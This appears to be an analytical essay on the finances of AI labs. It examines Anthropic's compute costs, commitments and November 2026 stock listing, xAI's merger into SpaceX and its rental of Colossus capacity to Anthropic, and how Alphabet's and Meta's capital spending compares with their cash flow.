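In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute, so the ratio was about 0.5. According to Zinner, the company says the ratio improved because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. A lab that has rented chips for the year pays the same rent whether or not they are busy, so each extra sale costs it very little until the chips are fully used and it has to rent more.

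Anthropic seems to spend a small part of its revenue on serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of revenue at $2.4 billion for the first half, or about 15 cents per dollar of sales. OpenAI's cost of revenue was 61 cents per dollar in the first quarter. Accounting differences may explain part of that gap, and part must come from the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT without paying. Anthropic also spent $9.7 billion on research and development, including researchers' pay. Kahn describes all of this as compute for research, which can't be right because the company's entire compute cost for the half-year was $8.9 billion.

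### Why the profit disappeared in the third quarter

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, because operating costs rose by $6.9 billion, to $17.5 billion, while revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Price cuts and discounts reduced the increase in revenue by about $600 million.

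Anthropic blamed the loss "primarily" on two costs, according to the amended filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity.

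The donation charges matter more to the change from profit to loss than this explanation suggests. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, which leaves out pay in shares and the donation charges, rose slightly, from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. Those excluded costs rose from about $1.2 billion to $3.0 billion, so the whole swing into loss came from costs that used no cash.

Anthropic's adjusted profit barely grew on $5.4 billion of extra revenue because compute was expensive. Adjusted profit fell from 19% of revenue to 15%. At 19%, it would have been about $3.2 billion, roughly $0.8 billion more than it was.

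Anthropic probably had to buy at short notice because it had planned cautiously. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports his reasoning that customers will go to competitors if Anthropic buys too little, and that the company may be unable to pay if it buys too much. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects revenue to beat about nine times in ten. A company that plans this way will often run short of chips and then pay more for extra ones. The added expense is reasonable as a way to avoid bankruptcy, but it reduces profits in good years.

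### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Press reports gave very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments, mainly because the company left the total blank in its October filing. Reporters added up the contracts themselves and included different ones in their totals. Anthropic published its own total on November 2.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| October 26, Forlini | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of signed agreements, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for more Google TPU capacity, starting between 2028 and 2031 |
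| October 26, Kahn | $475–750 billion | $475 billion of cloud contracts; adding $125.2 billion of equipment leases and the higher TPU estimate gives the top figure |
| October 27, Tully | $630 billion | Seven service agreements and equipment leases |
| October 28, Mowshowitz | About $800 billion | Probably Forlini's total plus the SpaceX deals and equipment leases |
| November 2, amended filing | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September and leases that have not started |
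| November 10, amended filing | $900.9 billion | The same, updated |

Another published figure, about $518 billion, roughly equals the equipment leases plus the $389.9 billion that Anthropic pledged to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. It probably leaves out smaller suppliers.

The November totals exclude compute deals with no fixed price, for which Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion as the capacity arrives. Including them raises the $895.4 billion to roughly $1.05 trillion to $1.07 trillion.

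Most of Anthropic's commitments are firm. Tully found that $441 billion of the $630 billion, or 70%, was non-cancellable. The firm portion has since grown to $681.6 billion, or 76% of the $895.4 billion total. The other $213.8 billion or so is in deals that Anthropic or its supplier can end, or that depend on conditions not yet met.

Anthropic's contracts with the three largest cloud companies are strict. It must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by 2033, and $110.0 billion with Amazon by 2036, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. If it uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It can leave these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach, although it can also drop any Microsoft capacity that never arrives. The SpaceX deals, worth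 up to $120.5 billion, are looser because either company can end them with 90 days' notice from early 2027.

Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitments. About 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered, which is less than one quarter's revenue at the current pace. The company now offers discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, which would shift some of the risk to those customers.

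### Could Anthropic pay if growth stopped?

The Associated Press wrote just before the listing that Anthropic would probably run through its cash quickly if it couldn't raise more soon. But the payments are spread over nearly two decades. About $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its share sales in November brought in another $117.6 billion before fees, for a total of about $250 billion.

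If revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter until the end of 2030, Anthropic would collect about $288 billion from customers over those 17 quarters. It would pay the $451.6 billion it has committed, plus about $79 billion for everything other than compute if those costs stayed at their third-quarter level. The shortfall would be $242 billion, which its cash would just about cover.

If revenue instead fell by a quarter and stayed there, Anthropic would run out of money in early 2030, assuming its payments after September 2027 are spread evenly. It could delay that by ending the SpaceX deals and cutting staff. Either way, it would owe nearly $450 billion for 2031 and later and have no cash to pay it.

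This calculation is crude because it leaves out the interest Anthropic earns and assumes that Anthropic buys no compute beyond its existing commitments. A lab that bought no more would also probably lose customers to labs that kept buying. Still, Anthropic has several years to respond to a slowdown, even though its commitments are thirteen times its current annual revenue. OpenAI has much less time because it has more than $100 billion in cash but burns $45 billion a year.

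### From renting capacity to buying chips

Anthropic's capex is tiny because it has so far rented its compute from cloud companies, which buy the chips and other equipment that make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. It plans to take responsibility for more of that equipment itself, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the land and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic buys or leases the chips.

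Much of this is still leasing. Forlini reports $125.2 billion of rent over five-year leases, not counting interest. Unlike with cloud rental, Anthropic gets dedicated machines for most of their useful life, so it bears the risk that they go out of date. In return, it avoids paying a cloud company's profit margin and relies less on companies that sell competing models and might keep scarce chips for themselves.

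Suppose a lab can rent a set of chips for $8 billion a year or buy them for $30 billion. Leaving aside power and maintenance, buying becomes cheaper after three years and nine months. Buying saves the lab $10 billion if the chips stay useful for five years, but costs it $6 billion more than renting if better chips make them obsolete after three. To buy, the lab also needs the whole $30 billion at the start, unless it can borrow the money.

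Suppliers are offering to help with that. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, some of it subject to conditions. Anthropic had drawn none of Google's money by the end of June.

Anthropic says the direct approach will let it replace expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. If it works, compute efficiency should recover. But chip purchases will count as capex, so Anthropic could spend cash much faster than before even while its operating result improves. Its half-year capex is unlikely to stay as low as $482 million.

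### $65 billion in May and a stock listing in November

Anthropic raised most of its money before it needed it. On May 28, 2026, it announced a $65 billion funding round that valued the company at $965 billion, including the new money. The investors received a little under 7% of the company. Large cloud companies had already promised about $15 billion of the round, including $5 billion from Amazon, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026).

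Four days later, on June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of its S-1. Over the summer, investors expected a valuation of about $2 trillion. By November AI stocks were falling, and Anthropic offered its shares at $70 to $78. Orders reached nearly seven times the number of shares on offer, so Anthropic sold more shares than planned and raised the price to $83. That price valued the company at about $1.49 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). The shares closed 17% higher on November 19, their first day of trading.

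News reports differ on how much Anthropic raised because the number of shares grew twice. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to strategic partners at the same price, and only some reports include that sum.

| Stage | Shares in the listing | Raised at $83 each | With the $26 billion private sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number first offered | 825 million | $68.5 billion | $94.5 billion |
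| Number sold on November 18 | 980 million | $81.3 billion | $107.3 billion |
| After the banks' extra purchase | 1,127 million | $93.5 billion | $119.5 billion |

The figure of $94 billion dates from the evening of November 18, when reporters knew that Anthropic had sold more shares than planned but not how many. It was a minimum based on the number of shares first offered. The number actually sold gives $107 billion. The banks that organised the listing then used their right to buy another 147 million shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20, bringing the final total to $119.5 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) confirms this total.

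The earlier estimate of $94 billion includes the private sale, so it is only by coincidence that it nearly matches the $93.5 billion from the completed listing, which does not.

Anthropic didn't receive all of the money from the listing, because its founders sold about 23.6 million of their own shares. The company's part was about $91.6 billion, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic halka arz sürecinin tamamlandığını bildirdi* (2026). Adding the private sale brings the total to $117.6 billion before fees.

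In exchange, Anthropic gave up about 8% of the company. OpenAI had sold about 14% of itself in March for a similar sum, $122 billion. Anthropic's new shareholders also get little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust elects most of the board, and the strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares.

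### Did revenue bring in the capital, or capital the revenue?

Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that developing and running frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", and that it competes for this compute with some of the world's "most well-capitalized technology companies". It warned that it must increase revenue rapidly to pay for its commitments, and said that it expects its growth rate to fall over time.

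These warnings are weak evidence about how much capital a lab needs. Lawyers list every serious risk in an S-1 so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned. A company selling more than $90 billion of shares also has an obvious reason to say it needs the money. Anthropic's actual finances are better evidence.

Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it in the bank. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Since Anthropic had spent so little of the money, the sums it raised in 2026 can't have paid for much of that growth. Investors seem to have been responding to the growth. When Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, it had just passed an annual revenue pace of $47 billion.

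Customers were also spending more, which money alone can't explain. Those who had been with Anthropic a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 2026, according to the filing, as reported by Rijo. The number of businesses spending more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900.

A comparison with OpenAI supports the same view. By September 2025 OpenAI had raised twice as much as Anthropic, but Anthropic passed it in quarterly revenue less than a year later. In the third quarter, with well over $100 billion available, Anthropic grew more slowly than before. Mowshowitz blames a period of weaker quality in Anthropic's models, OpenAI's strong new model Astra, and problems over how Anthropic retains customers' data. More cash would not have fixed any of those problems quickly.

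In its early years, however, Anthropic needed capital before it had much revenue. In the first half of 2025 its revenue was $1.16 billion and its compute cost about twice that, so investors had to pay for at least half of the compute, as well as the staff. Amazon and Google had been financing the company since 2023 and 2024, when it had achieved much less. Without those backers, Anthropic would probably not have had the models that businesses started buying in large quantities in 2026.

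Anthropic needed much less money than the amounts in recent headlines. It appears to have used up only about $10 billion of outside money before October 2026, based on everything it had raised minus its cash on hand. The $30 billion it had raised through September 2025 might have been enough, on paper, to pay its bills even if it had raised nothing more.

In practice, its suppliers might not have agreed to that. Anthropic pays for most of its compute as it uses it, so suppliers who build data centres for it years ahead need to believe it will be able to pay. A large bank balance helps persuade them, even if the company never spends it. The cash also let Anthropic buy $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, when a lab with less money might have had to turn customers away.

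Suppliers provided a smaller share of Anthropic's fundraising in 2026 than of OpenAI's. Cloud companies and strategic partners provided about $41 billion, or 22%, of the $183 billion that Anthropic raised in May and November, while Amazon and Nvidia promised two-thirds of OpenAI's March round. Anthropic relies on suppliers more for chips and credit than for investment, and its equipment leases depend partly on their support.

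The best explanation is that tens of billions of dollars from investors and suppliers got Anthropic to the frontier, and that the revenue it earned there then attracted much larger sums. Capital will now become more important again, because Anthropic's computing commitments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. To earn as much revenue per dollar of computing as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of annual revenue, three times its current annual rate.

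## xAI: a lab financed by Elon Musk's other companies

xAI, which makes the Grok models, is close to the reverse of Anthropic. It raised tens of billions of dollars and built data centres unusually fast, but it had few paying customers, and in May 2026 it agreed to rent a large share of its chips to Anthropic. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and its results now appear in SpaceX's public accounts.

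### From outside investors to SpaceX

Most of xAI's early money came from outside investors. It had raised about $22 billion by September 2025 and raised another $20 billion in one round in January 2026. Tesla, Musk's electric-car company, put about $2 billion into that round. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that SpaceX was also investing $2 billion. If Musk's companies made no other investments, they supplied about a tenth of the $42 billion total.

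Musk also merged xAI with two of his other companies. In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, paying only in shares. Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting its debts. In February 2026 SpaceX bought the combined company, also paying only in shares, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. xAI's owners therefore received a fifth of the merged business.

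The $250 billion price was high for a company with xAI's results. It was 78 times xAI's 2025 revenue, while the rest of SpaceX was worth 65 times its revenue and, unlike xAI, made an operating profit. SpaceX could defend the price by noting that outside investors had just valued xAI at a reported $230 billion in the January round, though some of them may have expected the merger.

SpaceX listed on the stock market on June 12, 2026. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated June 3, describes a plan to sell 555.6 million shares at $135 each, which would raise $75 billion before fees and value the company at almost $1.8 trillion. The filing lists AI computing first among the uses for the money.

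### What the AI business earns and spends

SpaceX reports xAI, X and the computing capacity it rents to other companies as a single AI segment. In 2025 the segment had revenue of $3.2 billion, an operating loss of $6.4 billion and capex of $12.7 billion. The $20 billion that some accounts give for AI capex that year is almost certainly SpaceX's total capex of $20.7 billion, which also included $4.2 billion for the satellite-internet business Starlink and $3.8 billion for rockets.

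| AI segment, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Operating loss | 1.6 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 1.3 | – |
| Adjusted EBITDA | +0.3 | −1.2 | −0.6 | +1.15 | – |
| Capex | 5.6 | 12.7 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| Capex minus adjusted EBITDA | 5.3 | 14.0 | 8.3 | 14.7 | – |

Adjusted EBITDA is operating profit or loss before depreciation, share-based pay and some one-off charges. Capex minus adjusted EBITDA is roughly the cash the segment needed, before interest and timing differences.

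The AI business's 2025 operating loss and capex add up to $19.1 billion, but this total overstates what the business consumed because it counts part of the cost of some chips twice. If xAI buys a chip for $30,000 and expects to use it for five years, it pays the $30,000 at once and records $6,000 of depreciation in each year's costs. Adding the first year's loss to that year's capex therefore counts the chip at $36,000.

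Depreciation and similar charges made up $3.6 billion of the segment's 2025 loss, some of it on equipment bought in earlier years. Stock-based pay added $1.1 billion, and restructuring charges, mainly settlements with former Twitter employees, added $0.5 billion. Without these charges the loss was $1.2 billion, so the segment needed about $14 billion in cash, or slightly more if it paid the settlements that year.

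Capex then grew much faster than in 2025. The $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 was an annual pace of about $31 billion, just above the $20 billion to $30 billion often quoted for a frontier lab. Capex doubled in the second quarter, when the AI segment accounted for $15.8 billion of SpaceX's $18.4 billion, according to Fortune (2026). It rose again in the third, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The nine-month total was about $40 billion, more than three times the figure for all of 2025.

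Revenue grew even faster, from a very low base. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the segment, which SpaceX now calls Super Intelligence, nearly tripled its revenue in the third quarter and overtook Starlink.

The AI segment probably also made an operating profit. SpaceX made $2.79 billion overall, and Starlink's segment made $2.37 billion of that, which leaves $0.42 billion for AI and rockets combined. The rocket business had lost $542 million in the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If it lost about as much in the third, the AI segment earned nearly $1 billion. That is much less than the $16.4 billion of capex, so the segment still needed a lot of outside cash.

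### Raising money and buying companies with SpaceX shares

Joining SpaceX gave xAI access to investors who might never have bought shares in a lab losing $6 billion a year. People who bought SpaceX shares in June got a stake in Starlink and the rocket business as well as Grok. The planned listing would raise $75 billion in one day, compared with the roughly $42 billion xAI had raised in almost three years.

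SpaceX can also pay for acquisitions in shares. In the second quarter, it agreed to buy Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion. Few labs could have paid that much in cash. SpaceX wanted Cursor's customers and its records of how programmers work with AI, which it expects to use to train Grok.

Paying in shares still has a cost, which rises as the share price falls. SpaceX fixed the value of the Cursor purchase at $60 billion, with the number of shares to be set by the average price over the seven trading days before closing. At $135 a share, it would issue about 444 million shares. By early August the price had fallen roughly 50% from its peak of $211, to about $105, and at that price SpaceX would have to issue about 570 million. It could not easily back out, because cancelling would have cost it $10 billion in fees.

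At its second-quarter rate of cash burn, SpaceX would use up the money left from its listing in ten months to a year. It expected to keep $74.4 billion after fees, or $85.7 billion if its banks used their option to buy extra shares, and it had to use part of this to repay a $20 billion loan. Peers, in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*, puts the second-quarter cash burn at $16 billion. Higher AI revenue should have slowed the burn since then, but capital spending has kept rising.

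### Starlink's profits and SpaceX's credit

Commentators often say that Starlink funds xAI. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* describes Starlink as "effectively subsidizing" xAI, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* says Starlink funds everything else. Starlink's segment earned $4.4 billion of operating income in 2025.

But very little of that was available to spend on AI. Starlink's segment had adjusted EBITDA of $7.2 billion in 2025 and spent $4.2 billion on capex, which left $3.0 billion. The rocket business used up all of that, spending $3.2 billion more than it brought in, largely to develop Starship, SpaceX's next rocket.

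According to the combined accounts for SpaceX, xAI and X, their operations generated $6.8 billion in 2025, while their capex was $20.7 billion. The gap of about $14 billion is roughly what the AI segment needed on its own. Investors and lenders covered it, providing a net $26.4 billion that year.

Starlink has helped xAI more by lowering its borrowing costs. Before the merger, xAI had issued secured notes at 12.5% interest. In March 2026 SpaceX repaid those notes and other debts of xAI and X with a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with other funding. The loan's interest rate was 4.58% at the end of March, even though SpaceX pledged no assets as security. The lower rate saves about $79 million a year for every $1 billion of the old notes.

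SpaceX's stronger finances explain only part of the saving. Lenders usually charge less when they expect to be repaid soon, and this loan was due in September 2027 at the earliest. SpaceX also had to use the proceeds of its listing to repay the loan within six months. Still, the lenders clearly cared about Starlink, because the loan's terms forbid SpaceX to move Starlink's assets outside the group.

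The bridge loan also passed xAI's old debts on to SpaceX's new shareholders. SpaceX used roughly $15 billion of it to repay existing debt, including early repayment charges. Some of X's loans dated from Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Since SpaceX must repay the bridge loan with money from its June listing, investors in the listing also paid for part of that purchase.

SpaceX will probably need to borrow much more. Gerut cites Melissa Otto of S&P Global, who forecasts capital spending of about $70 billion in 2026 and $197.4 billion in 2028, and expects debt to rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. The 2025 figure matches SpaceX's total liabilities, which include unpaid bills and customers' deposits, so the 2029 forecast may also include more than debt. SpaceX's actual borrowings were $29.1 billion in March 2026.

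### What X contributes

X provides Grok with data and potential users. People write about 350 million posts on X each day, and Grok can draw on them as they appear, which should help it answer questions about current events. How much the data improves the model in general is less clear. SpaceX cites Grok's results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, as evidence of the model's quality, but posts on X probably contribute little to those results.

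X also gives Grok access to a large audience. About 550 million people use X or Grok each month, and 117 million of them use Grok, but few pay for it. Grok's own plans had about 1.9 million subscribers in March 2026, up from 0.9 million in December, though the March count includes a new "Lite" plan. Another 4.4 million people paid for X's premium plans, some of which allow more use of Grok. OpenAI, which started without a social network, has almost 100 million paying subscribers.

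X has been a financial burden as well as a help. Its advertising revenue fell by $595 million in 2024 as advertisers left, recovered by only $116 million in 2025, and fell again in early 2026 while SpaceX rebuilt the advertising system. The whole AI segment had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. According to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), this was about a third less than Twitter alone once made in a quarter.

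### Customers and construction

xAI's sister companies can also be its customers. Tesla offers Grok in its cars and is working with xAI on Macrohard, a system of AI agents that would operate computers the way office workers do. So far, there is little sign that these arrangements bring in much money. The AI segment's revenue from sources other than advertising grew by $191 million between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. Subscriptions and data licences account for $189 million of that, so sales of other services to Musk's companies can hardly have grown.

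Outside customers transformed the segment's revenue. ICT Business lists Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI among the companies that rent the segment's computing capacity. Google's contract is worth $920 million a month from October 2026.

SpaceX could offer these customers capacity because xAI had built it quickly. xAI built its first data centre, Colossus, in 122 days and opened it with about 100,000 Nvidia chips. It built the first part of Colossus II in 91 days and a second part in 64 days, each with about 110,000 newer chips. SpaceX says the industry norm for a 100-megawatt data centre is about two years.

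The comparison overstates xAI's advantage, since the two-year figure is for building on empty land and xAI put Colossus inside an existing factory, but the difference is still large. Musk's other companies explain only part of xAI's speed. xAI opened the first Colossus in 2024, well before SpaceX bought the company, so it didn't need SpaceX's ownership to build quickly. It did benefit from Musk's way of running projects and from Tesla's large Megapack batteries, which help supply the sites with power.

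In June 2024 CNBC reported, citing internal Nvidia emails, that Musk had told Nvidia to send X and xAI 12,000 chips reserved for Tesla. Musk responded that Tesla had nowhere to install them yet. If that was true, the diversion did Tesla little harm and gave xAI chips months earlier than it could otherwise have got them.

The biggest plan for sharing hardware is Terafab, a chip factory that SpaceX and Tesla want to build. Intel joined the project in April 2026, but it is still mostly an idea. By June the companies had agreed on a general framework, but not on specific projects, dates or how much each would pay.

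### What it costs the other shareholders

All these arrangements involve a conflict of interest, because Musk makes decisions for both sides. The merger is the clearest case. Suppose xAI was really worth $200 billion in February and SpaceX was worth $1 trillion. SpaceX's old shareholders would have received 80% of a company worth $1.2 trillion, or $960 billion, and so lost $40 billion to xAI's shareholders. If xAI was worth more than $250 billion, they would have gained. Musk owned a large part of both companies, so a wrong price mattered less to him than to someone who owned shares in only one.

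Some of SpaceX's directors had ties to the other companies too. Antonio Gracias runs investment funds that also backed xAI, and Ira Ehrenpreis is a long-standing Tesla director. These ties make it harder to be confident that someone bargained hard for SpaceX's other shareholders, though they don't prove that the price was unfair.

Tesla's shareholders have objected more openly. In June 2024 a group of them sued Musk in Delaware, arguing that he had started a competing AI company and diverted staff and resources to it. In November 2025 Tesla held an advisory vote on investing in xAI. Holders of about 1.06 billion shares voted in favour, holders of 916 million voted against, and holders of 473 million abstained, so the proposal had only 43% support when abstentions are counted. Tesla still invested $2 billion in xAI two months later.

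The investment has done well on paper. Tesla's xAI shares became SpaceX shares in the merger, and SpaceX's share price rose from about $105 at the merger, adjusted for a later share split, to $135 at the listing. Tesla's stake would have been worth about $2.8 billion at that price. The gain doesn't settle the objection, since Tesla's shareholders could have bought SpaceX shares themselves, and some plainly didn't want to.

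SpaceX's shareholders have even less power to object. Musk expected to hold about 82% of the votes after the listing. He also owns most of a special class of shares, whose holders elect a majority of the board and are the only ones who can remove him as chief executive. The company's rules require private arbitration for certain shareholder disputes, which makes it harder to sue.

The AI business has cost those shareholders money. Without it, SpaceX would have had an operating profit of about $3.8 billion in 2025 instead of a loss of $2.6 billion. AI also accounted for 86% of capex in the second quarter of 2026, and Fortune attributes part of the summer's fall in the share price to worries about such spending. Analysts had expected SpaceX to spend $48.7 billion on capex in the year, but in the second quarter it was spending at an annual rate of $73.5 billion. By the third quarter the AI segment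 was probably adding to operating profit, mainly because other companies were paying to use its chips.

### Renting Colossus to Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent capacity at Colossus and Colossus II for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower payments in the first two months. That is $15 billion a year, almost five times the AI segment's 2025 revenue. The payments total nearly $45 billion over the three years (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

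At most $7.5 billion of the $45 billion was guaranteed. According to the original May filing, quoted in Willison (2026), either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. According to the June version, they could give notice only after the first three months, so Anthropic was committed to paying for about six months. The companies have since enlarged their deals to as much as $120.5 billion, and neither can give notice before early 2027.

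Anthropic got about 325,000 Nvidia chips, plus the accompanying processors, storage and networking, for $3,846 per chip per month, or about $5.27 an hour. Epoch AI assumed $1.50 to $3.00 an hour when it estimated the cost of training runs, although many of SpaceX's chips are newer and faster than the one in that estimate. The high price is consistent with Anthropic's complaint about the cost of short-term compute.

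At this price, a cluster of 110,000 chips would bring in about $423 million a month, so opening it a year sooner would earn an extra $5 billion before running costs. The AI segment spent $26.5 billion on capex from the start of 2023 to March 2026, and Anthropic's payments would add up to that in about 21 months. The true payback time is longer, because SpaceX would have to pay for power and staff out of the rent and xAI had leased some of its chips from others.

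SpaceX handed over a large part of its capacity to Anthropic. The first three clusters at the two sites had about 320,000 chips and drew 560 megawatts. At the same power per chip, Anthropic's share would draw about 570 megawatts, which is more than half of the one gigawatt SpaceX had in early 2026 and about 40% of the 1.4 gigawatts it had by the end of June. SpaceX said it still had enough capacity for its own models, including Grok 5, which it was training at Colossus II.

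Anthropic quickly became one of SpaceX's most important customers. The Next Web reports that a single buyer, apparently Anthropic, provided 19.5% of SpaceX's second-quarter revenue. That is about $1.5 billion, or 59% of the AI segment's revenue, from a contract that began partway through the quarter. At the full rate of $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion in the third quarter, half of the segment's revenue. Without that money, SpaceX would have had an operating loss of about $1 billion instead of a $2.8 billion profit, because it would still have had nearly all the costs of owning the chips.

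Renting so many chips to a stronger competitor is a surprising choice for a lab with plenty of money, but SpaceX presents it as a deliberate strategy. SpaceX says it uses its capacity for Grok or rents it out, depending on which is more valuable, and can take rented capacity back later. This explanation has some merit. Chips were scarce in 2026, and at more than $5 an hour even a successful lab might have rented some out, especially older ones that are less useful for training its next model.

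But the size of the deal suggests that xAI had no use for the chips that was worth nearly as much. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned about $1.70 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. At that rate, $15 billion of capacity could support roughly $25 billion of sales. The AI segment's second-quarter revenue was only about $1 billion, excluding its largest customer but including advertising on X. SpaceX also agreed to enlarge the deals and postpone the date when it could give notice, which it would hardly have done if it had badly wanted the capacity back for Grok.

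xAI used its money to get chips very quickly, but it did not attract enough customers to use them. The shortage of customers could be partly a matter of time. Anthropic had spent years building its business before its sales took off in 2026, while xAI released its first model only in November 2023. SpaceX bought Cursor partly to catch up, and a much better Grok could bring in customers as quickly as Anthropic's models did.

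Owning the chips also protected xAI from the worst effects of falling behind. If its models were unpopular, it could rent its data centres to a competitor and use the income to help pay for the next ones, whereas a lab that had spent its money on salaries and failed experiments would have little left to sell. But this works only while chips are scarce. Craig Moffett, an analyst quoted by EconoTimes, argues that SpaceX needs customers outside the technology industry to justify so much construction. If Anthropic leaves for cheaper capacity in 2027, SpaceX will have to find another tenant or a better use for several hundred thousand ageing chips.

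## Google and Meta: labs paid for by a parent company's profits

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, and Meta Superintelligence Labs, which makes Muse Wonder, get their money from their parent companies instead of raising it from investors. Both parents earn most of their revenue from advertising. Until 2026, they could cover their labs' costs with the cash their businesses produced. In the third quarter of 2026, both spent more on capex than their businesses produced in cash, and both have turned to the stock market for more money.

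### A budget instead of a funding round

A lab inside a large company works to a budget set by the parent's managers. They decide, typically once a year, how many people it can hire and how many chips it can use, and revise the figures as plans change. The lab has no valuation of its own and no bank balance that could run out. It also publishes no accounts, so outsiders can only guess at its costs from the parent's.

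The accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent, give a rough idea of what it spends on developing AI models. Alphabet reports separate profits for Google Services, which includes search and YouTube, and for Google Cloud, but it counts the development of its general AI models as a shared cost outside both divisions. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Services had operating income of $39.2 billion and Google Cloud had $11.1 billion, while Alphabet as a whole had $40.6 billion. Everything outside the two divisions therefore cost a net $9.7 billion. That includes head-office costs and experimental businesses such as the self-driving car company Waymo, so the shared cost of developing models was probably well below $9.7 billion. Anthropic's entire compute bill for the same quarter was $9.9 billion, but Alphabet's figure probably leaves out most of the cost of answering users, which falls on the divisions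 whose products use the models.

Meta's accounts show less about its lab's spending because they combine the lab with Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta (2026) reported spending $39.4 billion on research and development across the whole company in the first half of the year, up 57% from a year earlier. This also pays for virtual-reality headsets and the engineers who run the advertising system.

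### Capex overtakes cash flow

The table compares each parent's capex with its operating cash flow, which is the cash a business brings in after its running costs but before capex. Alphabet's 2026 figures come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), and its 2025 totals are calculated from the growth rates and 12-month figures given there. Meta's figures come from its own results and from *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026).

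| $ billion | 2025 | First nine months of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: operating cash flow | 164.7 | 127.1 | 42.3 |
| Alphabet: capex | 91.4 | 132.0 | 51.4 |
| Alphabet: capex as a share of cash flow | 55% | 104% | 121% |
| Meta: operating cash flow | 115.8 | 96.9 | 32.8 |
| Meta: capex | 72.2 | 85.8 | 34.9 |
| Meta: capex as a share of cash flow | 62% | 89% | 106% |

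These sums are far more than either lab uses. Google's data centres also run search, YouTube and advertising, and serve cloud customers, including Anthropic, in which Google owns a stake. Meta also uses its data centres to choose posts and ads for 3.6 billion people a day. Company capex is therefore a very loose upper bound on what each parent spends on hardware for its lab. It is not an upper bound on the lab's total cost, because it excludes salaries, electricity and some rent.

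Alphabet's position is also slightly better than it appears in the table. Google now sells complete systems built around its own chips, and Alphabet put $11 billion into inventory in the first nine months of 2026, probably much of it for those systems. This reduced operating cash flow, but Alphabet should get the money back when customers pay. Without the inventory buildup, capex for the nine months would have been about 96% of operating cash flow.

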